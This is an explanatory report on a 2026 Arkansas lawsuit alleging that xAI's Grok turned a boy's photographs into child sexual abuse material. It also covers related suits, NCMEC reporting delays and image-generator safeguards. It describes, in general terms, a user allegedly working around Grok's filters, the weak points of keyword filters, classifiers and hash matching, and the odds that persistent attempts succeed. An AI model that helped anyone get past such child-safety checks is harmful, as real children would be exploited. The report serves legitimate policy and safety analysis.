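# The fourth Potts Law Firm lawsuit against xAI over alleged Grok-generated child sexual abuse material

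## What is the fourth lawsuit, and what is known about it?

*John Doe v. x.AI Corp.* is a civil lawsuit in the United States District Court for the Western District of Arkansas (case number 5:26-cv-5204). The plaintiff is a 16-year-old boy, who sues under a pseudonym through his parent, "Jane Roe 4". The defendants are x.AI Corp. and x.AI, LLC, the companies behind the chatbot Grok, and X Corp., which runs the social network X. Potts Law Firm (2026), which represents the boy, announced the suit on 14 August 2026. The firm alleges that Grok turned photographs of him into child sexual abuse material, and seeks damages. It had announced three similar suits in the preceding weeks and describes this one as its first with a male victim. No court has found that any of the alleged conduct took place.

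"Doe" and "Roe" are placeholder names that American courts use for parties whose identities they have agreed to protect. A child normally cannot conduct a federal lawsuit alone, so an adult brings it on the child's behalf. In the firm's captions, Doe is the child and Roe is the parent. The 4 in "Jane Roe 4" seems to come from numbering the firm's client families.

### Grok and the company that makes it

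Grok is a chatbot that also generates and edits images and video. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* describes the function at issue in these cases, in which a user uploads a photograph and types an instruction, and Grok produces a changed version. Since August 2025, Grok has also had a "spicy mode" that permits sexual content.

People can use Grok in its own app or inside X. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* dates the connection with X to December 2024, when paying subscribers could first tag the chatbot in a post and get an edited picture as a public reply. Image generation opened to all X users a year later. Huo (2026), in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, reported in March that xAI owned X. X Corp. is probably a defendant because of this ownership and Grok's connection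 with X.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, changed its name twice in 2026. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it on 2 February, as Gerut (2026) reported that day in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, and sold shares to the public in June. On 6 July xAI was renamed SpaceXAI (Gizmodo, 2026). Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported on 4 October that the company would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump called for "Super Intelligence" as the preferred term. By late November, Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* was using the full name, SpaceX Super Intelligence, for the company, which is now SpaceX's AI subsidiary.

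Anyone following the litigation will see the company called xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI, and sometimes SpaceX, the name of its parent. The Arkansas captions use x.AI Corp. and x.AI, LLC, so "xAI" is the name that matches the court papers.

### What the terms cover

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, is sexually explicit imagery of a minor. US federal statutes still call it "child pornography", a phrase child-protection groups avoid because it suggests consent, which a child cannot give.

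"AI-generated CSAM" can mean a generated picture of a child who does not exist, or an innocent photograph of a real, identifiable child that someone has altered with an image generator so that it appears sexually explicit. Lawyers call the second kind a morphed image. The federal definition, in section 2256 of the criminal code, expressly includes morphed images. It covers a picture that someone has created, adapted or modified so that an "identifiable minor" appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. A minor is identifiable if people could recognise an actual person from the face, likeness or another distinguishing feature. The person may be an adult by now, if the source photograph showed them as a child.

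All four of the firm's suits are about photographs of real children, so on the firm's account these are morphed images, and each case has an actual child who can claim an injury. But CSAM is also a legal category, and a plaintiff who relies on the statute has to prove that a given image meets its test, regardless of how a press release labels the image.

### What a complaint establishes

A complaint opens a civil case by setting out the plaintiff's version of what happened and the legal claims that follow from it. The federal rules call for a short and plain statement, and the plaintiff need not attach evidence. But the lawyer who signs the complaint certifies that its factual claims have evidentiary support, or probably will after further investigation, and a judge can punish a lawyer who signs without a basis. A complaint is therefore more than a rumour, though it is still one side's account.

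The defendant can then answer, admitting or denying each allegation, or ask the judge to dismiss the case. In considering a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiff can try to prove the allegations but has not yet proved any of them. Findings come later, after a jury or judge has weighed the evidence and decided what is more likely than not.

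The public account of John Doe's case comes from a press release by his lawyers, Potts Law Firm, rather than from a complaint. The firm calls the material "alleged" in the headline and writes in the opening sentence that the child was "reportedly" depicted. A few lines later, it describes without qualification a boy "whose photographs were turned into child sex abuse material by Grok". Nobody outside the case can yet say whether the firm bases that description on account records, files seized by police, or an inference from how the images look.

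Potts Law Firm was vaguer about causation when it announced its first suit in July. It alleged that xAI's technology "played a role" in creating the images and pointed to Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which it said work without safety filters. The firm did not say in that announcement that anyone had used either mode on the child's photographs.

### The four Arkansas suits

The firm announced its suits about a week apart. The dates below are those of the announcements, and the filings may be slightly older.

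| Announced (2026) | Federal court | Case number | The child, as the firm describes them | Link to the Bentonville photographer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Eastern District of Arkansas, Little Rock | 4:26-CV-750-LPR | "Jane Doe", no age given | Stated |
| 30 July | Eastern District of Arkansas, Little Rock | 4:26-CV-772 | A daughter, no age given, under the name "John Doe 2" | Stated |
| 7 August | Western District of Arkansas, Fayetteville | 5:26-cv-05193-TLB | "Jane Doe 3", aged 6 | Stated |
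| 14 August | Western District of Arkansas | 5:26-cv-5204 | "John Doe", a boy aged 16 | Not stated |

According to the Western District of Arkansas' *Court Information* page, a case number there consists of a digit for the court office, the year, the type of case ("cv" is civil), a running number and a set of initials, normally those of the assigned judge. The numbers of the 7 August and 14 August suits both begin with a 5, which points to the Fayetteville office, and their running numbers are eleven apart.

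The inconsistency in the table's 30 July entry comes from Potts Law Firm's own announcement, which names the plaintiff as "John Doe 2, by and through Her Legal Guardian Parents" but describes the child as the family's daughter. "John" is presumably a mistake. If so, the announcement does not conflict with the firm's later statement that the 16-year-old is its first male client in these cases.

Potts Law Firm said the families in both July suits want damages for emotional distress, violations of privacy and other harms. The firm does not list such harms in its 7 August announcement, where it says only that it wants to hold the company responsible under the claims in the complaint.

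### Does the fourth suit come from the Bentonville case?

In its first three announcements, the firm tied each suit to the criminal investigation of a photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas, who faces felony charges over alleged AI-generated CSAM. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty to more than 200 charges. The firm does not mention him in its 14 August announcement.

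The omission may mean nothing. The firm called its new clients "another family", filed in the same court as it had the week before, and had said on 7 August that it expected more families to come forward, all of which suggest that this case is also linked to the photographer. PetaPixel describes the images that police found in his home as depicting young girls, whereas this plaintiff is a boy, but this is weak evidence against a link because a news summary may not cover everything police found. The firm also presents itself as a specialist in AI litigation, so a family with no connection to Bentonville could easily have found it after three rounds of publicity. A link still seems more likely than not, but that is a guess. Until the complaint or the firm confirms it, only three of the four suits have a stated link to the photographer.

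Whether the boy's photographs turned up in the investigation of the photographer affects how hard his case will be to prove. xAI says it identified the photographer's activity on Grok and reported it in April to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body to which online companies must report suspected CSAM. If the boy's photographs did turn up, there should be account records and seized files that help show which tool made which image. Without that evidence, he would have to prove who altered his photographs and that the person used Grok rather than one of the many other programs that can do it.

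### A different "fourth" in California

"Fourth" is the firm's count of only its own suits. NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* puts the total number of suits by individuals over sexual images from Grok at more than a dozen as of late November 2026.

The Arkansas case could also be confused with a proposed class action against xAI in San José, California. In mid-August, three days after the Potts Law Firm's announcement, Engadget's *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM* reported that "a fourth party" was pursuing xAI. That party is Jane Doe 4, a plaintiff in the California case. She is a Wyoming woman who alleges that her stepfather used Grok on childhood photographs of her, and she has no known connection with Arkansas. A different firm, Lieff Cabraser, began the California case on 16 March 2026 with its *Class Action Complaint* (2026) on behalf of Jane Does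 1 to 3, three teenagers from Tennessee. Jane Doe 4 was already involved by 9 July, when Michigan Public (2026) carried her account.

The plaintiffs' labels add to the confusion. Jane Doe 3 in California is a Tennessee teenager, and Jane Doe 3 in Arkansas is a six-year-old. Jane Doe 4 is the Wyoming plaintiff, while Jane Roe 4 is the Arkansas boy's parent. The case numbers also look alike, because the San José office uses 5 as its prefix too. The surest way to tell the cases apart is by whom they represent and whom they sue. The California plaintiffs want to represent a class, and their original complaint named only the two xAI companies. Each Arkansas suit is for a single child and also names X Corp.

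### Developments since August

By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported in any of the four Arkansas cases. The firm appears not to have announced a fifth suit, although it said in its second and third announcements that it expected to file more.

On 23 November Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok's sexual images, under their consumer protection laws. Responding to the two states in a statement quoted by Scripps News, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and said it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It had responded similarly over Arkansas in August.

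That month xAI sued the Bentonville photographer. According to PetaPixel, the company calls Grok a "powerful, neutral" tool in its complaint and argues that every image results from what the user asks for. Derek Potts, the firm's managing partner, told the Arkansas television station KATV that xAI marketed Grok as rebellious, promoted its spicy images when other companies did not, and should have had stronger safeguards against serious crime. Most of the legal argument in these cases depends on which description a court accepts.

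xAI wants the photographer to repay what it spends on defending the families' suits, along with any future suits connected to his alleged conduct. Here too the gap in the 14 August announcement has a practical effect. If the 16-year-old's photographs never passed through the photographer's hands, xAI has no obvious basis for sending him the bill for that case.

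## What happened in the Bentonville case, and how was it reported?

Russell Bloodworth, the photographer xAI is seeking money from, had run his business in Bentonville for about 15 years. No jury has yet heard the evidence against him. Almost everything public about the case comes from police, who had to justify a search and an arrest; from xAI, which is suing him; or from the families' lawyers, who are suing xAI. It therefore matters who supplied each date and number.

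### From the Grok accounts to the not-guilty plea

The earliest dates in the case come from xAI's August complaint against Bloodworth, which PetaPixel reported on. The company alleges that he opened four Grok accounts in March 2026 and that, between 30 March and 30 April, he uploaded ordinary photographs of real people, including minors, and worked around Grok's filters until the chatbot produced sexually explicit versions. xAI says it sent a report to NCMEC on 23 April and that this report led police to him.

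On 8 June, Bentonville police received a tip about CSAM made with Grok. That date comes from ThreatCluster's *Photographer Arrested for Generating CSAM Using AI* (2026), an automated summary of local news reports, so it is less reliable than a date from a court document. Police said in an affidavit (a sworn statement) that a detective found someone had used Grok to alter portraits of a girl from a professional shoot, and traced the originals to work Bloodworth had done for a local school. On 10 June, police arrested him on 100 counts of possessing CSAM and one count of possessing a controlled substance.

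Police say they found about 1,700 sexual images and videos of girls when they searched Bloodworth's home. Potts Law Firm (2026), in a notice of 16 July inviting other families to call, put the number of AI-generated images in the thousands. The police figure is the better one to use, though it may include files that Grok did not make. According to PetaPixel, police say Bloodworth generated the material with Grok, much of it from photographs of his young clients. ThreatCluster's *Photographer Charged with Creating Deepfake Child Porn in Arkansas* (2026) more cautiously reports that "many" of the files appear to have been made with Grok. The difference matters to the families because each has to connect Grok to images of their own child.

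By the time Bloodworth pleaded not guilty at his arraignment on 20 July, the 100 or so counts had grown to more than 200. Police arrest people on provisional charges, and prosecutors decide on the formal charges later, often after officers have searched the seized devices. The later charges also include creating deepfakes, under a new Arkansas law, which probably explains part of the increase, though there is no public breakdown of the counts.

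The number of counts does not reliably indicate the number of images or children. The Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Announces Benton Woman Pleads Guilty to Child Pornography Charges* (2026) describes another case, in which investigators found 184 images and videos and the defendant faced four counts of "distributing, possessing, or viewing" such material. The families' lawyers used almost the same words for the charges against Bloodworth. Because that wording covers someone who only possessed images, it does not by itself mean that he is accused of sharing them.

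Bloodworth was free on bond under strict conditions in late July. No trial date, change of plea or verdict had been reported by early December. The pending prosecution may slow the families' civil suits.

### How a report gets from a company to the police

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires an online company to report an apparent CSAM offence to NCMEC's CyberTipline once it has actual knowledge of it. The duty also covers morphed images. A company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. Since 2024, companies have also had to keep what they report for a year.

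The law leaves a great deal to the company's discretion. In *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, Shehan (2026), the NCMEC vice president in charge of analysis, told a Senate subcommittee in March that platforms need not look for abuse, remove content after reporting it, or send "timely, substantive, consistent information". The statute requires reports "as soon as reasonably possible" but sets no deadline in days. It lists details that would help an investigator, such as the user's identity, the location and the images, but lets the provider decide at its "sole discretion" whether to include them. It also does not require a company to close an account it has reported.

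The typical route has several stages:

1. The company's software, its staff or another user flags an image or a request, and the company sends NCMEC an electronic report.
2. NCMEC's analysts compare the report with others and try to work out where the suspect is, usually from an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.
3. NCMEC makes the report available to police in that area. In the United States this usually means one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children.
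4. The task force assesses the report and may pass it to a local police department. In Arkansas the State Police run the task force.
5. Local detectives find out from the internet provider whose connection it was, and ask a judge for a search warrant.

Imboden Live's *JPD announces arrest of a Paragould man on CSAM charges* (2025) gives an Arkansas example in which a user allegedly sent an illegal image on 25 November 2024. The state task force passed NCMEC's tip to Jonesboro police on 19 December, and the IP address led to a municipal utility, which matched it to a customer. The next police step the article reports was on 21 May 2025, five months after Jonesboro police received the tip.

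A weak report can fail at almost any of these stages. If it gives no location, NCMEC may not know which police force to send it to. Detectives may struggle to persuade a judge that there has been a crime if they don't have the images. In some parts of the country, police also need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has looked at.

### Why did the alleged use continue, and why did the arrest take seven weeks?

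According to xAI's dates, Bloodworth used Grok for 24 days before the company reported him and for seven days after. If ThreatCluster's date is right, local police received the tip 46 days after the report and arrested him two days later.

The reporting duty starts only when the company knows of an apparent offence, so the 24 days before the report are not necessarily a breach. xAI has not said publicly when its systems first flagged any of the four accounts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1619* (2026) dates the incident to 22 April, citing paragraph 42 of the first family's complaint. If the family means that someone altered their child's photograph on that day, xAI reported within about a day of it, which would look prompt for that child but would still leave three weeks of earlier alleged use to account for.

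The week after the report is harder for xAI to explain, because by then it knew about the material. One innocent explanation is that the company may have reported and closed one of the four accounts without realising that the same person had the other three. xAI's request that the court permanently bar him from opening another account fits this, since it suggests that closing accounts does not keep a determined user out. Or the report may have gone to NCMEC automatically while the accounts stayed open until somebody reviewed them. 30 April may also just be the day xAI closed the last account, or the last day in its records, with little happening in between. It seems unlikely that xAI left the accounts open because police asked it to, as companies sometimes do to avoid alerting a suspect, since Bentonville police apparently knew nothing until June.

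The date xAI suspended each account and the times of any images made after 23 April would settle most of this, and xAI has or should have both. Fernández (2026), who handles xAI's government affairs in the Americas, told the Senate that the company keeps the data behind its reports for 12 months, which would be until April 2027 for this report. Any image of a client's child made in that last week would be particularly damaging for xAI, because the company would have produced it after reporting the user.

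The Bentonville police seem the least likely cause of the seven-week delay before the arrest, since they needed only two days. By comparison, NewsChannel 5's *Recent Nashville arrests highlight AI's role in online child sexual exploitation* (2026) describes an arrest nearly eight months after Nashville police received their tip. The speed in Bentonville also suggests that the tip was usable when it arrived, since a detective was able to follow it to altered portraits, then to a school photo shoot, and then to a named photographer.

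Nearly all the delay therefore came somewhere between xAI and the local police. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, or about 58,000 a day, according to its *CyberTipline Report*. Even at that volume, reports can move very quickly when a child is in immediate danger. Shehan described a February 2026 case in which Louisiana police identified an abused infant and arrested the offender within five hours of NCMEC's referral. A report about altered photographs may well have waited behind cases like that. Analysts might have given it higher priority if they had known that the user photographed children for a living, but nobody has said whether xAI's report contained anything to show this. The state task force may also have held the tip for a time.

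According to PetaPixel, police described the 8 June tip in the affidavit as coming from X, the social network. They probably meant xAI and used the familiar name for a group of companies that has changed its names several times. But X Corp. may well have sent a separate report later, since NCMEC lists X.AI's reports under that company's own name. In that case, much of the apparent delay would disappear, and xAI's claim that its 23 April report led to the arrest would be much weaker. The report number in the affidavit, if there is one, would show which company sent the tip.

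### How good were xAI's reports?

A report that lacks basic details can also sit for weeks, and this was a serious problem at xAI in 2025. In March 2026, Grassley (2026), the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked NCMEC which companies it regularly had to contact about poor reporting. NCMEC answered that more than 90% of the over 135,000 reports xAI sent in 2025 had originally been unusable because they contained too little information about the user, according to the committee's summary, *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). NCMEC raised the problem with xAI's staff at its headquarters and eventually took it to X Corp. xAI then resent its past reports with more information, including locations.

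Grassley (2026) raised this with Musk in a letter of 8 April, adding that NCMEC now thought the reports had improved but could improve further. Fernández replied for xAI on 22 April, the day before the company says it reported Bloodworth. He wrote that xAI heard from NCMEC in late 2025 that its reports lacked useful details, "promptly arranged a live meeting", and by 10 January had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. He left out the approach to X Corp, but the two accounts agree on the main point, that the old reports were deficient and xAI redid them. This may be why X.AI is absent from NCMEC's 2025 list of "poor reporter" companies, those that gave no location in at least half of their reports.

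Fernández also wrote that "every report submitted in 2026" contained enhanced data, including names, email addresses and phone numbers where xAI had them. If so, the Bentonville report should have had enough information to identify a suspect, and missing details would not explain the delay well.

Jane Doe 4, the Wyoming plaintiff in the California class action, gives a very different account of a report from February 2026. She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her from a single childhood photograph. According to her complaint, as described in Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), xAI sent NCMEC one tip about him and included none of the abusive images. She also alleges that xAI withheld his IP address from NCMEC and the police even after officials asked for it several times.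 Police eventually found him, but he died two days after they searched his devices and charged him, so no criminal trial will test her account. xAI and the Wyoming agency whose task force worked on the case did not respond to requests for comment, and NCMEC declined to comment.

Her allegations and Fernández's letter can just about both be true. His statement about every 2026 report covers names, email addresses and phone numbers. He adds that xAI "has also enhanced its reports to include IP addresses", but he does not say when this began, and he does not mention attaching the generated images. An improvement in March or April would fit both accounts and the quick work in Bentonville. But nothing in his letter explains why xAI would refuse an IP address to police who had asked for it. If Jane Doe 4 can prove those requests, she has a stronger complaint than one about a poorly completed report.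 It matters what kind of request the officials made, because a provider may require a warrant or subpoena before handing over some account data.

NCMEC gave a better assessment in August. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), xAI now supplies subscriber details such as a name, date of birth and login IP address, includes the text of image requests where relevant, and gives a location in "the majority of reports". The committee credits Grassley's inquiry for these changes, including the resubmitted reports, although by xAI's dates the company finished resubmitting them three months before the inquiry opened.

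### What xAI's numbers count

In July, xAI sued a different user, a South Carolina man, over similar allegations. In that suit, the company claimed to have suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports in 2026, resulting in at least 244 arrests (quoted in Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*).

The July figure is more than 50,000 lower than the one in Fernández's letter, which said xAI had already sent over 127,000 reports by 22 April. A running total cannot fall, so the two figures must count different things, or one is wrong. The January resubmissions may be counted only in the April figure. The July figure might also cover only reports about generated images, excluding known abuse files that users upload. xAI has not publicly reconciled the two figures, so neither is yet a reliable measure of how much abuse passed through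 Grok this year.

The 244 arrests amount to about one for every 300 reports in the July count. This ratio is a weak measure of how useful the reports were, because arrests can come many months after a tip, some users are abroad, and police do not always tell a company what became of its report. Several reports can also concern the same person, as could easily have happened with Bloodworth's four accounts. The Bentonville arrest is presumably one of the 244, but xAI supplied the figure without listing the cases.

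NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, which contained nothing that police could act on. Amazon later had people review its reports and found that 99.6% were false positives. Without Amazon, the 2025 total is about 400,000, which is roughly six times the 2024 figure instead of 22 times.

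NCMEC's breakdown for 2025 shows how varied the reports are:

| Type of report | Number |
|---|---|
| From Amazon AI Services, with no usable information | 1.1 million |
| Users applying generative AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Some link to generative AI, with too little detail to say what | over 133,000 |
| Users attempting to create CSAM with an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
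| CSAM that companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, including chat | over 3,000 |

The accusations against Bloodworth would probably fall under the 30,000 attempts or the 7,000 cases of generation and possession, which together make up about 2.5% of the headline figure. The true number could be much higher, because the 133,000 reports with too little detail may include many similar cases. That group is close in size to the total number of reports X.AI submitted in 2025, most of which NCMEC found lacked detail. However, NCMEC has not said which companies' reports are in the group.

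It isn't even clear what the count includes. In June, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, asked NCMEC to define "generative AI nexus", the phrase it uses for all of these reports.

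## How do image generators alter a real photograph, and which safeguards can stop abuse?

A CyberTipline report comes after an image has been made. Whether xAI could have stopped the alleged images earlier depends on how its software edits photographs and what checks a company can add to that process.

### From an uploaded photograph to an altered one

When a user uploads a photograph and types an instruction, software encodes both as lists of numbers. The photograph's numbers represent features such as the face, pose and background, and the instruction's numbers represent what the user wants changed. The model uses both to compute new numbers, which a decoder turns into the pixels of a new picture. The company's servers then send the picture to the user.

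When an instruction calls for something that isn't in the photograph, the model generates it using patterns from its training images. The edit can't reveal anything the camera did not record. A morphed image shows the child's real face, though much of the rest is synthetic.

Many image generators work by diffusion, in which the model starts from random visual noise and removes it in steps guided by the encoded instruction. An autoregressive model instead builds the picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces text, predicting each piece from the instruction, the uploaded photograph and the pieces already produced. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes its Aurora model as autoregressive, trained on billions of examples from the internet and able to edit pictures that users supply.

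Less is known about the system in use in 2026. A notice on the Aurora announcement now directs readers to Grok Imagine as a newer model but does not explain its design. ImagineArt's *xAI Grok Imagine*, a page from a company that resells access, identifies the engine as Aurora. However, it also gives a release date of December 2024, so it may describe the older model. The distinction probably matters little for the lawsuits, because with either method the user supplies a photograph and an instruction, and the model computes the picture.

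Where the model runs matters much more. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor its use and block illegal results, while a developer that lets people download a model can no longer see how it is used. Most AI-generated abuse material comes from downloadable models, according to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026). Grok is a hosted service. The California plaintiffs allege in *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026) that xAI's servers generate the images even when another company's app sells access to Grok. If so, xAI could apply every safeguard described below to every request.

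### What "industry standard" refers to

The California plaintiffs call these safeguards industry standards and cite two documents from 2024 in particular. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first, guidance numbered AI 100-4. Thorn, a child-protection charity that builds detection software, published the second, a set of guidelines called *Safety by Design for Generative AI*.

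Neither document is binding. NIST describes "emerging best practices" and warns that no technique it covers is a complete solution, and Thorn's guidelines are voluntary. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) found that developers still do not universally filter CSAM out of their training data, about the most basic step on the list. A court could still treat the documents as evidence of what a careful company does, but they don't show that every competitor takes those steps.

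### Safeguards built into the model

The earliest safeguard is to clean the training data. A developer can compare images against lists of known CSAM, run detection software over the rest and leave out websites known to host abuse. These checks keep the model from learning directly from any abuse material they catch. The developers of LAION-5B, a widely used public collection of images and captions, tried to remove harmful content, but researchers still found real CSAM in it. Thorn's *Safety by Design One Year of Progress* says that filters built for adult pornography can miss signals specific to child abuse.

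Even if a filter removed all CSAM from the training data, a model could still generate it by combining concepts it learned separately. Ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults may be enough. Thorn therefore recommends removing pictures of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well it works to filter images of children out of training data. They compared more than 20 automated methods for finding such images. The best found 94%, which would leave millions in a collection of billions. They then trained models on filtered data and, since testing for CSAM itself would be illegal, checked whether the models could produce a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. With high probability, the models produced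 one within 12 attempts, though the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Filtering also made the models worse at producing innocent images, such as pictures of playgrounds. They concluded that such filtering gives hosted models limited protection and downloadable ones none.

Those experiments used only text prompts. In the Arkansas cases, the alleged user supplied the child's likeness by uploading a photograph, so removing children from the training data would probably help even less. The model's ability to generate sexual imagery matters more for this kind of abuse.

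The next safeguard is refusal training, in which developers show the model examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining them. They usually add standing instructions, known as a system prompt, that users don't see. These measures catch openly abusive requests but are less reliable when the wording doesn't make the purpose clear. Kale and colleagues describe image models as particularly vulnerable to disguised requests. Most developers also have no lawful access to CSAM and little data on how offenders behave, so their training examples may not resemble real attempts.

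The California complaint is inconsistent about system prompts. The plaintiffs allege that xAI used none of the industry standards they list, which include system prompts. A few paragraphs later, they acknowledge that a published Grok system prompt forbids CSAM, but argue that it was bound to fail. That argument is easier to defend than the claim that xAI had no safeguards.

### Checks on the request and the result

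Separate software can examine what the user has sent before the model starts work. The simplest version blocks listed words. It stops crude requests with little computation, but it ignores context, so it also blocks some innocent requests, and it misses any wording that isn't on the list. A classifier, a smaller model trained to sort material into categories, can assess the whole request and give it a score, but someone has to choose the score at which the system blocks a request.

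An editing tool must also check the uploaded photograph, and consider it together with the written request. A school portrait is lawful and so is a great deal of sexual text, so software that examines them separately may miss a request for a sexual image of a real child. If the company allows sexual edits of adults, the software must also estimate the age of the person in the photograph, which is hard with teenagers. Human judgements of age can be biased. NIST cites research in which most adults saw Black girls aged 5 to 14 as more adult-like than white girls of the same age, and people with that bias may label the pictures used to train an age classifier.

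After the model produces an image, another classifier can inspect it before the user sees it. This catches abusive results regardless of how the request was worded. It misses borderline images, including those of older teenagers and less obviously sexual ones, because current nudity detectors work best on clear nudity.

Companies also match images against databases of known CSAM, but this has limited use for a generator. The databases hold hashes, short codes that software calculates from an image file. With a cryptographic hash, the slightest change to the file gives a completely different code, so only exact copies match. A perceptual hash stays roughly the same after resizing or a change in brightness, so it can also find near-copies. Both need an earlier image to compare with, and a picture that Grok has just made has no entry in any database. Neither does the innocent portrait it was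 made from. The California plaintiffs describe hash matching as a way to block "similar, newly generated content", but it can do this only when the new image closely resembles one already on file.

Hash matching becomes useful once somebody has confirmed a new image as abuse. NCMEC has begun adding AI-generated CSAM to its hash database, so other platforms can recognise copies. That may matter a great deal for a child whose images have spread, but it can't prevent the first image from being made.

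### An output filter in numbers

Suppose a million requests reach the output check, and 100 of them have produced abusive images. Every rate in the table is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Companies disclose little about how their real filters perform.

| Assumed setting | Abusive images caught | Lawful images wrongly blocked | Abusive images that pass | Lawful images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
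| Lenient | 80% | 0.01% | 20 | about 100 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 5 | about 1,000 |
| Strict | 99% | 1% | 1 | about 10,000 |

At the middle setting, the filter misses five of the 100 abusive images (5%) and blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 lawful ones (0.1%). Fewer than 9% of the images it blocks are therefore abusive. This is a reason not to send every blocked image straight to NCMEC, which has already received a million unusable reports from Amazon.

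The strict setting blocks four more unlawful images, but also about 9,000 more lawful ones. That may well be justified when the picture shows a real child, since a user whose lawful request is blocked loses only an edit. A company that sells sexual content to adults has a commercial reason to disagree.

The table also understates the risk from a persistent user. If each attempt has a chance *r* of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, a formula Creţu and colleagues use to measure how hard a model is to misuse. With *r* at 5%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 64%. If the company suspends the account at the third blocked request, the chance that any abusive image gets through before the suspension is about 14%. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they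 show how much suspending an account can reduce the risk.

### Accounts, reports and traces

Account monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time. Dozens of blocked requests involving photographs of different children are a strong warning, even though a single ambiguous request may mean nothing. Monitoring can also help a company find abusive images that its filters missed. But it comes too late to prevent the first images, and it works poorly if one person can hold several accounts, as xAI alleges the Bentonville photographer did. Resold access could be another weak point if the reseller knows who the customer is and xAI sees only the request.

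Reporting is the last safeguard. It can lead to an arrest and protect other children, but it depends on an earlier safeguard detecting possible abuse, and a report can take weeks to reach a detective, as it did in Bentonville.

Some developers also put a watermark, often an invisible one, in every image their model produces. The watermark doesn't prevent anyone from making an image, and people can sometimes remove it. Mai and colleagues note that a watermarked file on a seized device can show which model made it and help police determine whether someone created the image or downloaded it. If Grok's images carry a watermark, it could settle whether Grok made the images of the 16-year-old plaintiff.

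### Can a model make sexual images of adults but not of minors?

The California plaintiffs argue that once a company allows sexual images of adults, it is "impossible to prevent" the model from producing sexual images of minors, and that the only sure protection is to prohibit all sexually explicit output. The public cannot yet tell whether the families in the Arkansas cases make the same argument, though it would help their case.

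This is close to right as a claim about the model alone. Kale and colleagues trained models on pictures of blond people and, separately, of people wearing glasses. The models could then generate blond people in glasses without having seen an example, but only with enough training data. Hair and glasses are much simpler than the real case, but the result agrees with that of Creţu and colleagues. When a model edits a photograph, it has even less to combine, because the child is already in the picture.

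A hosted product includes the checks around the model as well as the model itself. The research shows that nobody can currently guarantee that such a product won't produce CSAM, but it doesn't show that the product must do so whatever its maker does. Creţu and colleagues explain that researchers can neither prove mathematically that a model is safe nor test every possible input. A company can still reduce how often its product fails, and the plaintiffs' word "impossible" obscures the difference between a product that fails once in a hundred attempts and one that fails once in a million.

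Filtering sexual content out of the training data doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce it either. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2, a downloadable model, left out training images that scored high for sexual content, but Creţu and colleagues cite later work that still obtained explicit pictures from it. Removing a concept completely can work. Other researchers trained a model without any images of people and could not get it to produce a person, but few customers would want such a model.

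Still, a ban has one large advantage. The software only has to detect whether an image is sexual, without estimating whether a girl is 16 or 19. A company that permits sexual images of adults has to rely on its age estimates, which are weakest for older teenagers.

The plaintiffs leave out a middle option. A company could allow sexual images of invented adults but refuse every sexual edit of an uploaded photograph of a real person. This would not address wholly synthetic CSAM, but it would cover what the Arkansas families allege, and again nobody would need to estimate an age. Mai and colleagues describe a similar Minnesota law, which prohibits website and software owners from letting users "nudify" images of identifiable people, whether adults or minors. The plaintiffs therefore probably overstate their case when they say a total ban is the only answer. They may not need to go that far,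 because they could cite the narrower rule to argue that xAI could have built a safer product.

### What other companies promise

The companies' stated policies, including xAI's, all forbid CSAM, but they differ on adult material. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI have much more restrictive content guidelines, while xAI offered a "spicy mode" to verified adult subscribers. Verifying a subscriber's age does not establish the age of the person in an uploaded photograph.

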